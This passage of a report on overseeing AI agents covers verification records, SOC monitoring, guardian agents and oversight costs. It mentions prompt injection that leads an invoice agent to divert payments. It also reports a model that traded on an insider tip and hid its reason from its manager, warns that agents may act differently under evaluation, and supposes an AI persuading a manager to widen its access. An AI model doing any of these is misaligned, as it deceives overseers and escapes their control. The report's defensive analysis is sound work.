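NIST's work on agents is at a much earlier stage. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a NIST project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. NIST renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" on the same date to follow an executive order on terminology. Both agent overlays are still proposed use cases, with no draft on the page, and only the overlay for predictive AI has a published outline. A supplier that claims to comply with NIST's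 agent overlays is therefore claiming to meet controls that NIST hasn't published.

### What a proof of execution establishes

Auditors who work from traces have to trust whoever made and stored them. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that would use cryptography to reduce the need for that trust. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, a company with a commercial interest in the idea.

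Before a run, a contract fixes what the agent may do, under which policy and for how long. The agent can only propose actions. A gateway checks each proposal against the contract and signs its decision to allow or refuse it. A separate program, the effector, holds the only credentials that can change anything. Before carrying out an allowed action, the effector must get a signed confirmation that the recorder has stored the event. The stored events form a hash chain, so later changes to them are detectable.

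Afterwards, a validator checks that the contract was in force, that every action had a valid approval within its scope, that refused actions changed nothing, that the chain is intact, and that the recorded inputs and settings match. If all these checks pass, the system issues a signed certificate.

A certificate is strong evidence that the record is intact and that the contract authorised the actions in it, but it doesn't establish that the actions were wise. Rhodes and Kang state that a contract that authorises harm produces a valid record of harmful execution. For example, the fraudulent change to account 7731 gets a valid certificate if the invoice agent's contract allows it to change suppliers' bank details, but the gateway refuses the change if the contract requires a clerk's confirmation first.

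The guarantee also depends on how the firm runs the system. The proof assumes that nobody has stolen the gateway's or the recorder's signing keys. An attacker's chance of getting a certificate for a run that broke the rules is then at most

negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers forged signatures and broken hashes. The other three are the chances that an action went unrecorded, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock went wrong. Cryptography doesn't make them small. A thief who bypasses the gateway to reach the accounting system leaves no event, so the auditor still has to compare the certified events with the accounting log.

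In tests of a prototype on one machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which is trivial for an invoice that takes 11 seconds to process. A typical record took up 1.1 KB after compression, although the documents and tool replies needed to replay a run could add ten to a hundred times as much. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every altered record and every action that skipped the gateway. Rhodes and Kang note that these results confirm only that the mechanism works as built, because such attacks fail the checks by design. They did not test stolen keys or a system spread across several machines.

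### The limits of suppliers' assurance reports

Customers can rarely run their own tests inside the company that supplies their agent or model. Suppliers usually offer an outside auditor's report instead, often a SOC 2 report (SOC here means System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre). In the more thorough version, an accountant tests the supplier's controls over a period of time, including those for server access and approving changes.

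The report is useful for those questions, but it covers only the services and dates it names. Suppose the invoice agent's model provider sends a report for the calendar year 2025. The firm fixed the model at a version it tested on 1 September 2026, so the accountant probably examined nothing related to that version. The report may also exclude subcontractors, including the data centre that runs the model, and its conclusions usually depend on customers operating certain controls themselves. No supplier's report covers the firm's decision to let one agent both change bank details and approve payments.

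An auditor can issue a favourable opinion while listing controls that failed in some tests, so the exceptions are worth reading. The customer should then check whether those failures affect its own agent.

FINRA's list of effective practices for outside suppliers helps fill some of the gaps. It includes asking how a supplier uses generative AI, recording the versions of its software, assessing the supplier's own suppliers, and reviewing default settings. FINRA also recommends including suppliers in tests of the incident response plan. At the invented firm, the auditor could ask the model provider for its record of one randomly chosen model call and time the response, then include the provider's emergency contact in the next shutdown test. If the provider refuses, the audit report should list those controls as untested.

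## How monitoring agents differs from established security operations

A firm that already has a SOC could cover part of the work of monitoring agents by connecting them to its SIEM and leaving the rest to the analysts. *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, from the American security training organisation SANS Institute, finds that a typical SOC concentrates on triage, threat detection and incident response. Agents require all three, but SOCs developed these skills by looking for intruders, and an agent can do harm without any intrusion.

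| Function | Established SOC | Monitoring an agent in a business process | Change for the SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the team watches | Staff accounts, machines and ordinary programs | Also agents using their own permissions, and anyone whose text they read | Needs adapting |
| What counts as harm | Break-ins, stolen data, disrupted systems | Also a permitted action with a wrong business result | New |
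| Known attacks | Shared lists of malicious files, addresses and techniques | Few fixed patterns, because attackers can reword an instruction | Needs adapting |
| Normal behaviour | Mostly changes gradually, as people change jobs and habits | Steady on a narrow task, but may change overnight with a new model version | Needs adapting |
| Speed | An intruder often has to explore before stealing anything | An agent can misdirect a payment within seconds | Needs adapting |
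| Records | Mostly with the firm and its cloud suppliers | Also with the model provider and the bank | Needs adapting |
| Judging an alert | A security analyst decides | The analyst and the process owner decide together | New |
| Containment | Isolate a machine or block an account | Also have people take over the agent's work | Needs adapting |
| Protecting the logs | Separate storage, restricted access, synchronised clocks | The same | Unchanged |
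| Running an incident | A duty rota, emergency contacts and a written record of decisions | The same | Unchanged |

### Harm without an intruder

An analyst usually starts by asking whether the rightful user controls the account. If a thief has Anna's password, the SOC blocks her account. In the short-delivery case, the right agent used the right account for its assigned task, and blocking the account would not recover the €200 overpayment.

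Thyaga Vasudevan, an executive at the security vendor Skyhigh Security, similarly argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *The SOC Is Entering the Age of Agentic AI* that SOC tools look for activity that doesn't belong, whereas companies set up agents to behave like approved users. This is fair for a single wrong payment, which can look like approved activity, but an agent that suddenly copies the whole supplier file would still stand out.

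Judging business results is new to the SOC, but other parts of the firm already do it. Accounts departments have long reconciled payments, and banks have staff who investigate fraud. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agent may have broken a rule while checking a new client. Deciding whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client takes knowledge of the business as well as skill at triage.

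The firm therefore has to send each alert to people who can judge it. At the invented firm, alerts about suspected stolen credentials or hidden instructions could go to the SOC, and alerts about wrong amounts or missing goods to accounts payable. An alert about a payment to an unconfirmed account should go to both, because the payment could be a theft or reflect a legitimate change of bank.

The usual SOC metric is also poorly suited to monitoring agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years in a row. By that metric, a €200 overpayment and the diversion of €180,000 each count as one incident.

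### Attacks without signatures, and the problem of speed

A signature is a recognisable mark of a known attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Once one company has found the file, others can use its fingerprint to block it, but an injected instruction has no such fingerprint.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that in December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and users' text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text, and the NCSC says prompt injection may be worse and harder to counter.

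Companies can still share some useful details, because a thief who rewrites the instruction for every victim may reuse the same bank account or email address. The Australian Signals Directorate says that information about threats to agents is still developing, because existing catalogues focus on language models and industry reports focus on misuse of platforms. It cites OWASP's list for language models as an example, but OWASP's newer list for agents fills some of that gap.

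Sharing and detection may both be too slow for an agent that moves money. Greene's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats and Defenses* reports that 68% of organisations detect attacks on identities, such as the use of stolen passwords, within 24 hours. By then, the invented firm's worst scenario would have cost €1.92 million without the payment cap.

Having records split among several companies is less unusual. SOCs already depend on cloud providers for many of their logs, and they can use the same contract terms on access and retention for agent records.

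### What personnel security can offer

An agent with a valid account resembles a trusted employee in some ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person".

Personnel security, the usual way to manage this risk, combines checks before an organisation trusts someone, monitoring afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Martin and Mercer argue that all three have counterparts for AI, despite profound differences between people and machines. They acknowledge that evidence for many personnel security practices is limited, so a method borrowed for AI may be unproven even for people.

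Limits on access work well for agents too. Employees often collect permissions as they change roles because nobody removes the old ones. This is called privilege creep, and it happens to agents when developers add tools. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might also persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise. The process owner should ask to see cases where it failed before agreeing, just as with an employee.

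Continuing review also transfers well to agents. Organisations use behaviour analytics on their staff and give colleagues a confidential way to report concerns. The clerks who work beside the invoice agent may notice odd decisions before any software does, so they need an easy way to report them. Martin and Mercer also liken cross-checking between language models from different suppliers to colleagues noticing a problem. That comparison is weaker, since the models may make the same mistakes.

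Vetting needs more adaptation to work for AI. Employers check an applicant's identity, criminal record, work history and sometimes debts. Martin and Mercer accept that none of these checks maps directly onto AI. The closest equivalent to a CV is a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and test results. They imagine that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could one day keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

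A firm can examine an agent far more thoroughly than a job applicant, because it can run thousands of test cases before deployment. In *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, IT Brew reports that human testers from Scale AI got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a task with several exchanges. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Unlike a person's work history, test results may also no longer apply once the provider changes the model.

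Investigators who suspect an employee look for motives such as debts, grievances or pressure from outsiders, but this approach transfers poorly to AI agents. Martin and Mercer instead trace an AI system's "intent" to its design, its instructions or behaviour that nobody foresaw. They discuss an experiment in which a language model acted on an insider tip about a share, although it had information that the company disapproved of insider trading. They explain that the model pursued its stated goal of making money and did not infer, as most people would, that it should do as management wished.

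That explains the trade better than it explains why the model then consistently hid its real reason when reporting to its manager. A firm can check the agent's statements against the records without settling whether this was deceit in the human sense.

Deterrence works on people who fear dismissal or prison, but it is unclear what could deter an agent in the same way. Martin and Mercer propose deterring outside attackers instead, by persuading them that the organisation would detect any attempt to manipulate its AI. Deterrence should also work on employees. A clerk is less likely to misuse the invoice agent if the accounting log records who made each request.

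Martin and Mercer predicted in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (January 2025) that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, but by October they wrote only that an AI insider might be. For a narrow business agent, the opposite seems more likely, because the firm can record everything an invoice agent reads and does, then rerun it on the same invoice. It can't do either with a clerk. Their original prediction is more plausible for an agent that controls its own computer or can alter its logs.

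### Whether SOCs have time for agents

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) is probably the best recent evidence on security operations centres (SOCs). With support from sponsors, SANS surveyed 444 security staff and, separately, 69 senior executives. The report found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report as explaining that analysts often adopt these tools individually, with little organised checking of the results.

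Another figure from the survey may be a better guide to how SOCs will treat agents. Only 45% of SOCs monitor, even partly, equipment such as industrial control systems and connected devices. Such equipment can be vital to a business but falls outside ordinary office computing, and SOCs could neglect a finance department's agent for the same reason.

Estimates of the number of alerts vary widely. CIO Dive reports on a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 IT and security practitioners, commissioned by the AI company Crogl, in which organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pulled the average up to nearly 1,000, so the median is a better guide for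 most firms. Both companies benefit if SOCs appear overloaded.

How much work a new agent adds for a SOC depends on how many alerts the SOC already handles. The invoice detector described earlier, which flags 1% of harmless cases, raises about 20 alerts a day. That is 20% more work for a SOC with 100 daily alerts, but less than 0.5% more for one with 4,330. The busier SOC could still miss a real alert. Real invoice alerts arrive only every five and a half days, so if it investigated a random 37% of the detector's alerts, it would examine a real one about every 15 days.

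SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the company TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts a day would require nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is right for eight-hour shifts, since the alerts would take 750 hours. But 94 is not a realistic staffing estimate, because many alerts concern the same event and a sensible SOC doesn't give every alert the same attention.

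None of these figures measures how well SOCs monitor business agents. The Ponemon survey comes closest, with 36% of organisations reporting a strong ability to detect whether AI tools could be leaking data. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents. Both results are self-assessments, so respondents may have overrated or underrated their own controls.

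### Shared standards after decades of practice

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that computer security had decades to build shared tools, standards and expertise on what to log and which threats to look for, while agent monitoring has much less time. They are right about the shortage of time, but computer security is less settled than they suggest.

In SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (2025), 42% of SOCs said they put all incoming data into a SIEM without a plan for retrieving or analysing it. Splunk, which sells SIEM software, lists the main causes of inefficiency in SOCs in its survey *State of Security 2025*. Poor integration between tools was a problem for 51% of respondents, and 28% spent too much time converting data into a common format. In the Ponemon survey, 49% said their data was too dispersed and difficult to standardise.

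Agent monitoring can also reuse much from those decades, including SIEM software, sign-in standards and incident procedures. OpenTelemetry already offers a common format for traces, but the format has no stable version, and the field lacks a large shared collection of real incidents to learn from.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose a standard trace that would record the model an agent called, the tools it used and the data it accessed. The standard would also specify who may read the trace and how long companies keep it. For a business process, the trace would also need a case number and the account or record that changed. Srikumar and Nguyen add that companies needn't wait for an industry standard to monitor their riskiest agents more closely.

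### Who should oversee the agents

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are still software on computers and networks, exposed to many of the same threats as other software. Separate teams could also miss attacks that cross between systems. In the invoice fraud, the attack starts in an email, passes through the agent and ends in the accounting system. If an AI team watched only the agent and the SOC watched everything else, neither would see the whole attack. But the agencies acknowledge in the same guidance that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

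Others favour a dedicated oversight layer. The Australian Government says its proposed control tower is for business and system owners as well as governance teams. It would trace errors, show which version of each agent is running and recommend or automate responses to incidents. It would also compare the cost and quality of the models that agents use, which is not normally a SOC's job. The best argument for it is that somebody needs an overview once agents from several departments depend on one another.

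Gartner's guardian agents are themselves AI systems. Gartner (2025) divides them into reviewers, which check AI output; monitors, which track actions for people or other software to follow up; and protectors, which can block actions or change permissions. Gartner argues that people cannot keep up with many agents exchanging messages at high speed.

A guardian agent that can change permissions is also a valuable target, since an attacker who controls it may control every agent beneath it. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports Gartner's advice to monitor guardian agents in real time and keep logs of their actions that nobody can alter. It also reports Gartner's forecast that by 2029 guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies drop about half of the existing security systems that protect their agents. Because the market is young, this forecast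 is a poor reason to cancel a working product today.

A third school would rely mainly on limits that apply before an agent acts. Vasudevan argues that by the time a SOC discovers a compromised agent, the damage may already be done. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* makes the more persuasive argument, that language models are "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and restrict those tools with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, such as the payment cap.

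Srikumar and Nguyen object that such limits assume the firm can predict failures, whereas monitoring is meant to catch those it can't. The short delivery supports their objection, because the €200 overpayment broke no limit. Limits can also conflict, and someone then has to decide which takes priority. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix, a monitoring supplier, gives IT Brew the example of an agent that must not access personal data but must answer a user whose question depends on it.

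In practice, the three approaches are compatible and differ mostly in what to pay for first. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends hard limits, several independent monitors and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. Vasudevan would keep detection, but no longer as the first line of defence. Gartner (2026) recommends continuous monitoring for agents that act autonomously, together with enforced limits, rapid reversal and automatic stops.

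Monitoring costs vary greatly with company size. For example, a small firm might spend €100,000 a year on one agent, and a bank €50 million on 1,000 agents. Gartner expects companies to spend 5% to 7% of their agent budgets on guardian agents by 2028, up from less than 1% now. The table uses that share as a rough price for an oversight layer. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about five people, each assumed to cost €60,000 a year.

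| Approach | Small firm with one agent | Bank with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing security framework | €300,000 a year for its own cover day and night, or a shared outside service whose analysts don't know the firm's suppliers | Little extra for night cover, but considerable work to connect the agents and train analysts with process owners |
| Dedicated oversight layer | €5,000 to €7,000 a year, plus someone's time to run it | €2.5 million to €3.5 million a year, plus a team to run it |
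| Limits before execution | Perhaps a few days to set up a payment cap, then a phone call for each new account | Limits for hundreds of processes, each with an owner who keeps them current |

The small firm should start with limits. It can keep its inventory in a spreadsheet and use an outside service for security alerts, as long as that service can reach the process owner at night. The bank needs all three, because its existing SOC cannot judge every business decision and no one person can keep track of 1,000 agents. Its control tower should at first only read records and raise alerts, so that the bank can learn how often the tower is wrong before letting it stop payments.
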